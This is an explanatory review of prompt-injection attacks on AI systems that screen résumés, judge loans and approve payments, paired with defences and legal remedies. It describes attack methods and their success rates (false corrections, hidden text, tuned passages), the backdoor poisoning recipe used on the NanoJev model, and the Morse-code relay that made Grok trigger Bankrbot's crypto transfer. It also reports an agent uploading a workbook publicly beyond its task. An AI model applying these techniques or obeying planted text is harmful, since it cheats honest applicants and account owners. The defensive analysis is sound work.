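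Employers often rank candidates instead of judging each one separately, so text planted in one résumé can harm honest applicants without changing their files. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank ten invented candidates for a job in IT support. When all ten were equally qualified, adding one sentence of praise to a résumé moved it up an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, and 0.6 places with the older GPT-4o Mini. An explicit instruction to rank the candidate above everyone else moved the résumé up 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o Mini.

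A candidate who moves up a ranking displaces others. If an employer interviews the top three and a planted sentence lifts the seventh candidate to third, the honest applicant who was third is rejected. Neither that applicant's file nor the employer's policy contains anything suspicious.

In a second test, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. Baxi and colleagues conclude that planted text is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. This holds for simple praise, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 the explicit instruction moved less experienced candidates up by 6.5 places. If those candidates started in the bottom half, at about eighth place on average, the instruction took them nearly to the top.

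The advantage shrank as more candidates planted text. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally qualified candidates, it had almost vanished once eight of the ten did so. An applicant who expects everyone else to plant text would gain little by doing the same, but could drop several places otherwise. The experiment used synthetic résumés for a single job, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to other jobs.

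### How often applicants hide text

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. The researchers used software to find text that was tiny, nearly invisible against its background or otherwise hard to see, then used a model to judge whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. This process flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. Manual checks suggest about 86% of the flags were correct. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had not flagged, but they treat the 1% as a minimum because a sample that small could easily miss rare cases.

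More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction to the model. Applicants had hidden mostly lists of skills, along with some invented or copied experience. The shares reported in the paper imply that only about 140 résumés, or 7 in every 10,000, contained an instruction. By contrast, almost all the hidden text found in CVs for *PhantomLint* (2025) told the model to recommend the candidate, but that study was meant to find hidden prompts and did not measure how common they were.

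Hidden keywords, the most popular method, had the lowest success rate in ten of the twelve settings in Mu and colleagues' tests. They could still help applicants, because many recruitment systems sort résumés by keyword before a model assesses them. Some of the hidden lists date from 2019, before employers used language models to assess résumés.

Accounts conflict on whether hidden text in résumés is becoming more common. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a summary of the hireEZ study, describes the practice as accelerating quickly. In the study's own data, 0.6–0.8% of résumés from employers' applicant-tracking systems contained hidden text from 2019 to 2023. That share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In a second set of résumés, from hireEZ's candidate-matching product, the share fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024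 to 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of résumés with hidden text in this set still grew, because total applications grew faster than the share fell.

The researchers had no records of who got an interview, so the study does not show whether hiding text helped anyone. In Taktile's estimate of possible losses, Roelofs and colleagues calculate that a lender with 50,000 applications a year, averaging $250,000 each, would lose about $8–20 million if planted text reversed 1% of its decisions, or 500. If borrowers planted commands as often as these job seekers did, about 35 applications would contain one, far fewer than the 500 reversals in the estimate, and many models would not follow it. Borrowers may be more tempted than job seekers, though, because an approved loan application pays out at once.

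### Extracting figures and applying fixed rules

In the applications described so far, the model makes the decision. A lender could instead have the model copy figures from the documents, such as monthly income and debt payments, and let ordinary software apply fixed rules to them. Telling the model to approve the loan would then have no effect, because the model can't approve loans.

Lending Agent goes further by using its model only to talk to the customer, while fixed code works out eligibility and price from the application record. According to the documentation, if somebody hides an instruction in the employer name field, the worst expected result is a confusing chat reply. That is reasonable for this design, although the customer can still lie on the form.

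An attacker has more room when the model extracts figures from documents. If a lender rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, an applicant who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,500 on debts should be rejected, because the ratio is 50%. If hidden text makes the model record an income of $4,000, the calculated ratio falls to 37.5%, and the software approves the loan by correctly applying the rule to a false income. The reverse error, recording $3,000 for an honest applicant who earns $4,000 and has the same debt payments, would make the software reject someone who qualifies.

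Models may be more likely to copy a false value from a document than to obey an order in it. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested five models on turning industrial documents, such as safety sheets, customs papers and suppliers' offers, into structured records. Text that told the model to abandon its instructions succeeded in 30% of trials on GPT-4o and never on a Claude Sonnet model. Text that replaced a true value with a false one succeeded in 100% of trials on GPT-4o and 45% on the Claude model. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction looks like a normal part of the job, since real users often tell a model that a value is wrong.

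These rates probably overstate how often a loan applicant would succeed. In half of the trials, the researchers put the text at the end of the prompt, which an applicant usually can't do, and attacks of all kinds succeeded more often there (73.2%) than inside the document (57.0%). Software counted successes by searching the output for expected words, so it may have included responses that repeated the false value only to warn about it. Even so, the gap between the success rates for orders and false values is large enough to matter to anyone who hopes extraction alone will solve the problem.

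Fixed rules help most when each figure has an assigned source. In Taktile's bank statement attack, the real credit score of 520 was in the form data, so a rule that always took the score from the form would not have used the false 740. Income is harder to verify, because the applicant's own documents may be the only evidence. Software can at least check whether the deposits on a statement add up to the stated income and whether the balances are consistent. Watson and colleagues also recommend comparing several sources.

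This approach suits loans better than résumés. A credit agency can confirm a debt, but an employer has no comparable record of how well a candidate knows a programming language. If a model extracts a candidate's years of experience, an invented job in white text will increase the total. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think applicants hide skills instead of commands partly because recruitment systems already break résumés into fields. If so, most of the hidden text in their sample was aimed at the extraction step.

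Fixed rules also leave less room for judgement. A model can take account of a letter explaining that a missed payment followed a hospital stay, while a fixed rule counts only the missed payment. Fixed rules don't stop an insider either, who could change the 40% limit to 20% and reject many good applicants. But the lender can test a one-line limit in code and compare it with the approved version. A change to the wording of a long policy is harder to spot, and its effect on the model is harder to predict.

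### What a rejected applicant can demand

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain why they rejected an applicant. NCLC (2026), a consumer-law group, points out that this requirement covers decisions made with AI. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant. The lender must give the main reasons or say how to obtain them, and a vague reference to internal standards is not enough. If a credit report contributed to the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to a free copy and a chance to dispute mistakes.

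Such a notice, known as an adverse-action notice, can expose a false figure. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and reads that the lender recorded $3,000 will know that something is wrong, though a notice that gives only "insufficient income" as the reason is less useful. A corrupted policy or model is much harder to discover this way. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, had a model explain each denial by choosing from nine official codes, such as credit history, employment history or collateral. None of the codes covers tampering with the policy, so the model would pick a reason that fitted the file, the lender would send it in good faith, and the applicant would have little cause to doubt it.

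Job applicants in the United States have weaker rights, because federal law does not generally require employers to explain a rejection. An employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a background report from an outside company must first give the applicant a copy of the report, but this rule does not cover a model that reads only the résumé.

European law gives loan and job applicants a way to challenge an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's preamble lists automatic refusals of online credit applications and automated recruitment as examples. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies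 on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. These rights apply whether the decision is made by fixed rules or a language model. The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, which would cover a false income figure.

A lender can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and making the final decision itself. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could probably apply to a company that sells résumé scores to employers. Human review helps an applicant harmed by planted text only if the reviewer goes back to the original documents, because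 the model's summary may contain the same error.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that address attacks more directly. Under the Act, most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants are high-risk. Their makers will have to protect them against outsiders who try to alter their output, and will also have to build in logging and allow for human oversight. Lenders and employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously harms them.

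The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for systems used in employment and access to essential services, which include credit. Systems already on the market by then can benefit from a grace period, so a lender's existing model may stay outside the new rules until somebody significantly changes its design.

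## Access and transactions approved wrongly

An application that unlocks an account or sends a payment may act within seconds after the model approves the request, and sometimes nobody can undo the result. Lenders and employers can usually correct a wrong decision if somebody notices it in time.

The attacker also needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong approval (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An operator who tried 20 attacks on the same model before launch would probably see all of them fail.

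### A game with an access code

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game of the same name that simulates a bank. Each player protected an account with an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The game saved this defence only if the model, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered "access granted" when it received the code between the two instructions. Other players then attacked the account by putting their own text in the code's place, without seeing the instructions or the code. If the model answered "access granted", the attacker took part of the account's balance. Otherwise the defender earned a small reward.

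The access code made the game more like a real application. Without it, a player could have won by telling the model never to let anyone in. Toyer and colleagues therefore score a model on how often it resists attacks and how often it accepts the right code.

Players gained access either by hijacking the model, making it grant access without the code, or by getting it to reveal the code and then entering it. The second method often worked because many players had repeated the code in their instructions. The researchers released 126,808 attacks (69,906 distinct) and 46,457 defences (39,731 distinct). They believed this was the largest collection of attacks written by people against models that follow instructions.

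Attackers improved quickly because the game showed players the text and result of every attack on their own account, and players copied the attacks that had worked against them. Within nine weeks the most popular approach changed from a plain order to a role-play in which the model was a talking door, and then to a rare word that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly. The game later offered other models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was still the defender in 78% of attacks on other players, according to *What Victims Take Away* (2026). The data therefore mostly record attacks on one model, which is now very old.

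Ordinary software could have checked the codes without error. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes rejected correct codes, so a player who had stolen one might have to enter it several times. The researchers chose this task because its results were easy to score, but an operator would have no reason to give it to a model.

### Attacks on a model that only picks answers

Many decisions do require a model because they depend on what a message means. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, is built for these decisions and writes no text. The application sends it a question and a "state", which contains the user's message and any relevant records. Jev can return a choice from a list of up to 255 options, the probability that the answer is yes, or a score on an ordered scale. It is fast and cheap. In one evaluation, it came close to GPT-6's accuracy on judging preferences and facts at 0.36% of the cost.

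Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, tested in October 2026 whether a user could control these answers. Their attacker knows the question and the allowed answers but can't see or edit the application's own records, and can change only the user's text. To illustrate the danger, the paper describes a bank that asks Jev whether to approve a $25,000 transfer to a new recipient. The researchers did not test bank transfers, however. They tested three customer-support tasks, with 200 cases for each:

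- **Support routing:** Jev chose between billing, technical support and delivery. The attacker wanted billing, but every case belonged to one of the other two teams.
- **Subscription cancellation:** Jev decided whether the customer was asking to cancel. The attacker wanted a yes, but no customer was asking to cancel.
- **Issue severity:** Jev rated a fault from 0 to 2. The attacker wanted a 2, which means that the customer can't work at all, but every fault was milder.

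Jev answered all 600 clean cases correctly, so whenever its answer matched the attacker's target, the added text had changed the decision. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Added text | Routing | Cancellation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore the context | 96.5% | 100.0% | 47.0% |
| Pretence that the task is finished | 2.5% | 88.5% | 18.8% |
| Pretence of another role | 93.5% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
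| Persuasive appeal | 59.3% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| False correction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Tuned passage | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |

The first four are standard attacks with fixed wording, and each did badly on at least one task. The false correction is written separately for each case. It states that the earlier information is wrong or out of date, then adds invented circumstances that support the attacker's answer. The tuned passage is the same for every case in a task. The researchers developed it on a different, older model without feedback from Jev, so an attacker would not need to test it on the target first.

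An attack can cause a wrong decision even if it isn't the one the attacker wanted. Persuasive appeals almost never produced the attacker's target severity score of 2, but they cut Jev's accuracy from 100% to 56.3%. In about 42% of cases, Jev gave a different wrong score.

These results don't show that Jev would approve a fraudulent transfer. On a support desk, the customer's message is the main evidence of what the customer wants. If a customer describes a crash and ends by saying that the real problem is a double charge, a human agent might also send the message to billing. A bank has records that could contradict the customer, and none of the three tasks tested whether Jev would rely on the records or the customer's message.

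A separate privacy test gives better evidence that Jev follows instructions in a user's text. Jev received records that contained a private fact, such as whether the customer had heart disease. The user's message asked Jev to choose one support team if the fact was true and another if it was false, and a second message swapped the teams. Jev's choices revealed the fact in every case for all four attributes tested. An attacker could therefore learn about a person's health from the name of the team Jev chose, such as "billing".

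### Valid answers that are wrong

Suppose an application gives Jev a question *q*, the application's records *s*, the user's text *u* and a set of allowed answers *A*. Jev calculates a probability for each allowed answer *a*:

*P*(*a* | *s*, *u*, *q*), for every *a* in *A*

The operator controls *A*, so Jev can't return anything outside it. But the attacker controls *u*, which affects the probability of every answer in *A*, including the one the attacker wants. If *A* contains only "yes" and "no", software that checks the format will accept a wrong "yes".

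The restriction does prevent some attacks. Planted text can't make Jev write a fake login request or garble its answer so that the next program fails. It also can't make Jev choose an action that the operator left out of *A*. If a support application offers only "send to billing" and "send to technical support", no message can make Jev choose a refund, but one could if the operator added refunds to the list.

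Jev's probabilities are a less reliable safeguard. TypeSafe trains the model so that about 90% of the answers it gives a 90% probability should be right. At best, this holds across the kinds of messages used to check it, whereas an attacker looks for a message that makes the model assign a high probability to a wrong answer. A bank might stop some attacks by requiring a probability of 99% instead of 50% before it releases a payment, but Wang and colleagues counted any probability of at least 50% as a yes and did not report how a stricter threshold would perform.

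### Backdoors in a decision model

An attacker who supplies the model itself can prepare it to give the wrong answer when a message contains a certain trigger. Wang and colleagues tested this on NanoJev, a small open model that they could train themselves. In their scenario, a malicious provider publishes a model with this backdoor, a company downloads it, and the attacker then includes the trigger in a message. The public model that NanoJev is based on had more than 900 downloads in a month.

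The researchers started with 1,000 clean training examples for the three support tasks. They added 50 or 100 poisoned examples (5% or 10% of the clean total) with a trigger in the message and the label changed to "billing". They also added examples from the other two tasks that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the backdoor would affect only routing. One trigger was a rare word and the other was a famous name.

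They trained NanoJev either by having it copy the labels or by rewarding it for matching them. The table shows how often the trigger then produced "billing", and the model's accuracy on all three tasks without a trigger. Where there are two accuracy figures, the first is for the model trained with the rare-word trigger.

| Training | Poisoned examples | Rare word | Famous name | Accuracy without a trigger |
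|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0% | 2.0% | 84.0% |
| Copying labels | 5% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 92.3%, 92.6% |
| Copying labels | 10% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 90.4%, 90.5% |
| Rewards | 5% | 82.8% | 98.2% | 92.5%, 94.0% |
| Rewards | 10% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 91.7%, 93.2% |

An ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor because it uses ordinary messages. If the trigger appears in one message out of 10,000, a random test set of 200 messages has only a 2% chance of containing it. Even if it did, the backdoor would probably change just one answer, which would look like a normal mistake.

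A buyer who compared accuracy would have preferred the backdoored models, which scored higher than the original because the clean examples had taught them the tasks. The table does not include a model trained only on the clean examples, so it doesn't show whether the poisoning reduced accuracy.

Testing with the trigger present would expose the backdoor, but the buyer doesn't know which of countless words or names to try. Filters that look for commands would also miss the trigger. If the trigger is a name, though, innocent customers may also use it and draw attention to the fault.

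The paper illustrates the danger with a model that decides whether to send suspicious transfers for fraud review and skips the review when it reads the trigger. Like the bank transfer, this example was not tested in an experiment. Wang and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from and scanning it for backdoors, but they did not test whether scanning would have found their own backdoor.

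### The transfer from Grok's wallet

A real payment went wrong in May 2026 because one AI system treated another's output as a command. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. Bankr gives X users a cryptocurrency wallet that they can control by posting to its bot, Bankrbot.

Grok had acquired its wallet almost by accident, after a user asked it in March 2025 to name a new cryptocurrency for Bankr to create and it suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reported that part of every DRB trade then went to a wallet linked to Grok's account, and that these earnings soon passed $500,000. Bankr's developers made their bot stop answering Grok, because nobody had designed Grok to look after money.

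That block was no longer in place on 4 May 2026. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs what happened from posts and transaction records:

1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a token that represents membership of the Bankr Club. This reportedly gave the wallet wider powers to transfer money.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained Morse code.
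3. Grok decoded the message and published the result in a reply. The reply tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send DRB to the attacker.
4. Bankrbot accepted the reply as a command and sent three billion DRB.

Grok only had to decode Morse code, not decide to spend anything. Decoding is harmless for a chatbot, and the output became dangerous only because Bankrbot was reading it. Bankr explained afterwards, in a post quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". Bankrbot therefore treated a post from Grok's account as a command from the wallet's owner. This is reasonable for most accounts, but Grok publishes text at the request of strangers. According to Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so the post could not have expressed a human owner's wishes.

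If the reports are right, Bankr's system also wrongly relied on a membership token, giving a wallet more powers for holding one even though a stranger could have sent it. That mistake would be in an ordinary permission rule, not in a language model.

The transfer is on a public ledger, and Bankr confirmed that prompt injection had caused Grok to issue the instruction. The exact wording of the prompt is less certain because the attacker's post was gone before CryptoSlate could examine it. BeInCrypto values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* values them at about $200,000. FinBox Research's *Infinite Loop#31*, a newsletter from a lending-software company, gives $204,000 and describes a command hidden in a coding prompt instead of in Morse code. The newsletter is probably wrong about the method, since the other accounts are more detailed and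 agree with each other.

About 80% of the money was returned. A group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered to return it only after they had learned his personal details, and the remaining 20% was still in dispute. Most victims could not expect to identify a thief so easily.

Bankr recognised the danger in 2025 and blocked Grok's replies, but 0xDeployer said that the block was left out when the company rewrote its agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

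### Keeping authorisation in ordinary code

Blocking one account stops only that account. A more general solution is to let ordinary code make the decision, as with the fixed rules for loans. The model only proposes a payment, and the code checks who owns the wallet, where the money is going and whether the amount is within the limit. The code never reads the message that led to the proposal, so the message's wording cannot raise the limit.

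By August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. At those limits, an attacker would need 300 days to take $150,000 from a wallet. Owners can also restrict transfers to a list of approved recipients, with a waiting period for changes, or give an agent read-only access.

Such limits also protect against honest mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case in which a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for cryptocurrency worth about $320. The agent sent its entire holding of another token, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. This was reportedly an error, not an attack, but a $500 limit would have stopped the payment regardless of why the agent made it.

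*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) compared coded rules with a model's judgement in a small experiment. Two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and a Haiku model, were each given a wallet and ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both models ignored a fake invoice, and Opus also declined two of the more dangerous requests. But both proposed sending money to a fake service they had found in the documentation. A list of approved recipients blocked the payment, and so did a guard that checked transactions against fixed rules. When the researchers scripted the same payment, two versions of a model judge approved it.

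Each model attempted each task only once, and the researchers had told both models that they were in a test environment, which may have made them more careful. The models resisted most of the attacks without help. The fake service still shows that a believable description can mislead the judge as well as the agent, so a second model is a poor substitute for a fixed rule.

The approval also has to apply to the exact payment that the software will make. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) describes the theft of more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Attackers had altered the screen on which staff approved transactions, so the staff saw a routine transfer, but their approval gave the attackers control of the wallet. No language model was involved, but a model that summarises a payment for approval could mislead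 people in the same way. European payment rules already require the approval code for an online payment to be tied to its amount and recipient, so changing either invalidates the code.

Some newer products separate proposing a transaction from approving it. *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a payment tool that MoonPay added to Grok in August. Grok prepares the transaction, and the user approves it with a passkey, a login credential kept on the user's own device. A stranger who tricked Grok could still get it to prepare a bad payment, but the user would have to approve it before it went through.

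### What fixed rules cost

Fixed rules also block payments that the owner wants. An agent that can pay only approved recipients can't pay a plumber the owner has never used before, even for an urgent repair. A $500 limit blocks a $700 flight. The owner can change the rule, but if each change takes effect only after a waiting period long enough to stop a thief, the plumber's payment will be delayed too. Bankr's list of approved recipients is off by default, presumably because many customers would find it too restrictive.

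This gives up some of an agent's ability to handle requests nobody planned for, which is the reason to use one. The more freedom an agent has, the harder it is to write rules for everything it might do. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* gives the example of an OpenAI agent that uploaded a workbook to a public website during training, although its task called for local files. A list of permitted destinations could have caught this, but only if the software had recorded where the file was going. The paper's tools can't yet extract that information from arbitrary programs that an agent writes and runs. An operator can make the agent safer by forbidding it to run such programs, but this also makes it much less useful.

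Rules also can't answer every question that Jev handles. Code can compare a payment with a limit, but the model has to choose which team should deal with a customer's complaint. A wrong choice there is easy to correct because the billing team can forward the ticket. Cancelling a subscription is more serious, so instead of acting on the model's answer alone, the application can open the cancellation page and let the logged-in customer press the button. That adds a step for every honest customer who had already asked to cancel.

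## Detecting malicious instructions before the model decides

Fixed rules limit the damage after planted text has misled a model. An operator can also screen each file or message beforehand to keep planted text from reaching the model. Screening methods detect different signs of an attack, and each misses some attacks that another would catch.

### Comparing the page with the file

Text that software can extract but a person can't see deserves suspicion whatever its content. *PhantomLint* presents a tool of the same name by Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne. The tool searches PDFs and web pages for such text.

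1. The tool extracts the text and compares each passage with ten phrases typical of planted instructions. An embedding model does the matching, so the wording can differ.
2. If a passage looks suspicious, the tool finds the smallest area of the page that it occupies and draws that area as an image.
3. Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the words in the image.
4. The tool reports any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the image.

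This comparison works no matter how somebody hid the text. In 26 test documents, the tool found white, tiny and transparent text, text beyond the edge of the page or under a picture, and text in a font that draws every letter as a blank. OCR software can read some near-white letters that people can't, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

The tool also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, and flagged none of six documents with visible instructions. But Murray had collected most of these documents by searching Google for phrases similar to those on the tool's list. The tool would probably miss a hidden list of skills, the most common kind of hidden text in the hireEZ résumés, because such a list resembles none of the ten phrases. Checking every passage against the page would catch it, but would take longer, and OCR mistakes could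 cause the tool to flag more legitimate text. The existing version already takes about 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

Many applications convert a PDF to plain text before they screen it, which discards the evidence that some of the text was invisible. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) measured the effect on detection in *CrackedPDFs*. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught about 25% of the hidden instructions in the test files when given only the extracted text. A detector that also used details of the file, such as the position, size and colour of the text, missed 2 of 973 malicious files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones.

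Models that used only these structural details did much worse. A text-only model scored perfectly, but the researchers discounted the result because the model had learned to recognise markers that their own software left in the files. The combined detector also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. In a test on acrostics, which spell out an instruction letter by letter, it scored the malicious file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A model reading the file might not notice the acrostic either.

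### Converting files to a standard form

An operator can remove hidden text without first deciding whether it is malicious. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes software that converts each submission to its readable text and section headings. It drops comments, hidden layers, revision history and metadata such as the file's author and keywords. It also deletes characters that take up no space, which an attacker can put inside a word to stop a filter from recognising it. Finally, it deletes characters that make text appear in a different order from the one in the file.

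A simpler approach is to convert every page to an image and give the model only the words that OCR software reads from it. In Keuper's test, this kept white and very small text out of the model's input.

Both approaches can damage legitimate files. OCR software may misread a digit in an applicant's income. Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside some words, so a rule that removes all such characters would misspell them. Neither approach removes an instruction written in ordinary black type.

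### Measuring how improbable the text is

Attackers who use automated search often end up with jumbled text, which a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁))

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to token *t*ᵢ after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 16, the perplexity is 16. The screen flags any text above a chosen threshold.

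Measuring perplexity works well on a document that is mostly gibberish, such as the blockers made by trial and error. A short jumble in a long file is harder to find. If a CV has 1,000 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 16, adding 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 raises the file's perplexity only to about 17. Scoring the file in sections of 40 tokens solves this problem, because a section that is half jumble scores about 126. Scoring short sections also causes more false alarms, since part numbers, chemical names and foreign addresses can look just as improbable in a short section.

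Like the fluent blockers, a plainly worded command would pass this screen, which is therefore useful mainly against automated attacks that produce odd wording.

### Setting a task with a known answer

Planted text that distracts the application's model may also distract another model, and the operator can use this as a test. In known-answer detection, an idea from 2022, software draws a random key and tells a separate detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then adds the untrusted text. If the key is missing from the answer, the text has probably diverted the model. In symbols, the software flags a text *x* if

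*k* ∉ *g*(*s*ₖ ⊕ *x*)

where *k* is the key, *s*ₖ is the instruction to repeat it and *g* is the detection model.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector model that is told to repeat a key when given a text. If it fails to repeat the key, the text is flagged as containing a planted command. An ordinary model used this way wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of one kind of optimised attack. A model that resists injection will repeat the key even when the text contains a command, so the researchers trained the detector to be more likely to follow planted commands. They alternated between tuning planted text to mislead the application's model while leaving the detector able to repeat the key, and training the detector to fail to repeat the key after reading that text but still repeat it after clean text.

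After three rounds, a detector based on Mistral 7B, a small open model, flagged at most 1% of clean texts in any of seven tasks and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. Each check took about 1.6 seconds. The detector also flags harmless instructions, such as a chatbot user's directions for handling a pasted document.

The method failed when the attacker wanted the application to do its usual kind of task but give a different result. Liu and colleagues tuned planted text to evade the detector and control a sentiment rating, which classifies a text as positive or negative. The detector missed at most 6% of these attacks when the application was doing another task, such as finding spam, but 87% when the application was already rating sentiment. In that case the attacker can change the rating by altering the data, without an instruction that would stop the detector from repeating its key. Applicants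 who want a higher score are in a similar position, because the application is already scoring them.

### Asking a model to find the instructions

A separate model can also look for planted instructions directly. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary commercial models for this, without further training. The screening model checks whether the untrusted text contains an injection. If it does, the model quotes the injected passage, software finds and deletes it, and the application's model reads the rest.

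The researchers tested this method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack scenarios, using GPT-4.1 to perform the tasks. The table compares several screening methods.

| Screen | Clean items flagged | Injected items missed | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% |
| DeBERTa, a small trained classifier | 28.41% | 22.03% | 18.92% |
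| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 38.63% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

GPT-4.1 was vulnerable to injections when acting as an agent but detected almost every one when detection was its only task. The attacks were easier to detect because they were explicitly worded as commands and asked for something unrelated to the user's job. Older and smaller models were less reliable. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections. Adding a definition of prompt injection to its instructions cut the misses to 16% but raised false positives from 0.06% to 11%.

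DataSentinel did much worse on AgentDojo than in its own tests. The comparison was probably fair, since three of DataSentinel's five creators also worked on PromptArmor. However, DataSentinel's own tests used short language exercises, whereas AgentDojo uses the output of software tools. PromptGuard's results varied even more. It missed about three-quarters of the hidden instructions in the generated PDFs, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it flagged 60–100% of clean texts, depending on the task. An operator therefore needs to test a detector on the kind of files it will screen.

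Attackers who adapt to a known defence do much better than static tests suggest, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found.

### Persuasion and false facts

A detector that searches for commands can't catch an attack that contains none, such as a false statement. Suppose two loan applicants both write that they earned $4,000 a month last year, and only one is telling the truth. A detector that reads only this sentence has to flag both or neither. A better classifier would not help, because telling the applicants apart requires an outside record of their incomes.

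Persuasive text is hard to detect for a similar reason. Praise is normal in a reference, and so is a correction in a lender's notes. The invented grading examples that got past OSS-Guard also looked like ordinary material.

If an attacker hides a false claim, comparing the file with the page can expose it, as long as the software checks every passage, not just those that resemble commands. None of these screening methods is likely to help if the claim is in plain view.

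### False alarms on code

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* measures how often commercial filters block harmless requests. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings. The tests ended before 10 March 2025.

The three platforms' input filters blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and 53%, 91% and 92% of 123 jailbreak prompts. The third platform's filter blocked only two more jailbreak prompts than the second's, but 125 more harmless ones.

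Unit 42 found that the filters often mistook requests to review ordinary code for attacks. These requests accounted for the only false positive on the first platform, all six on the second and 25 of the 131 on the third. However, the numbers for the first two platforms are tiny, and most of the third platform's mistakes were on mathematics questions. Filters may misread code because it consists largely of commands. If so, a programming teacher or an employer hiring software developers would probably get more false alarms than these overall rates suggest. A security conference would have the same problem with papers that quote planted instructions to study them.

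### Why most flagged applicants may be honest

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications and 1 in 1,000 contains an injection. If its detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of honest applications, it will flag 95 applications with injections and 999 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
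|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged applications that are malicious is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

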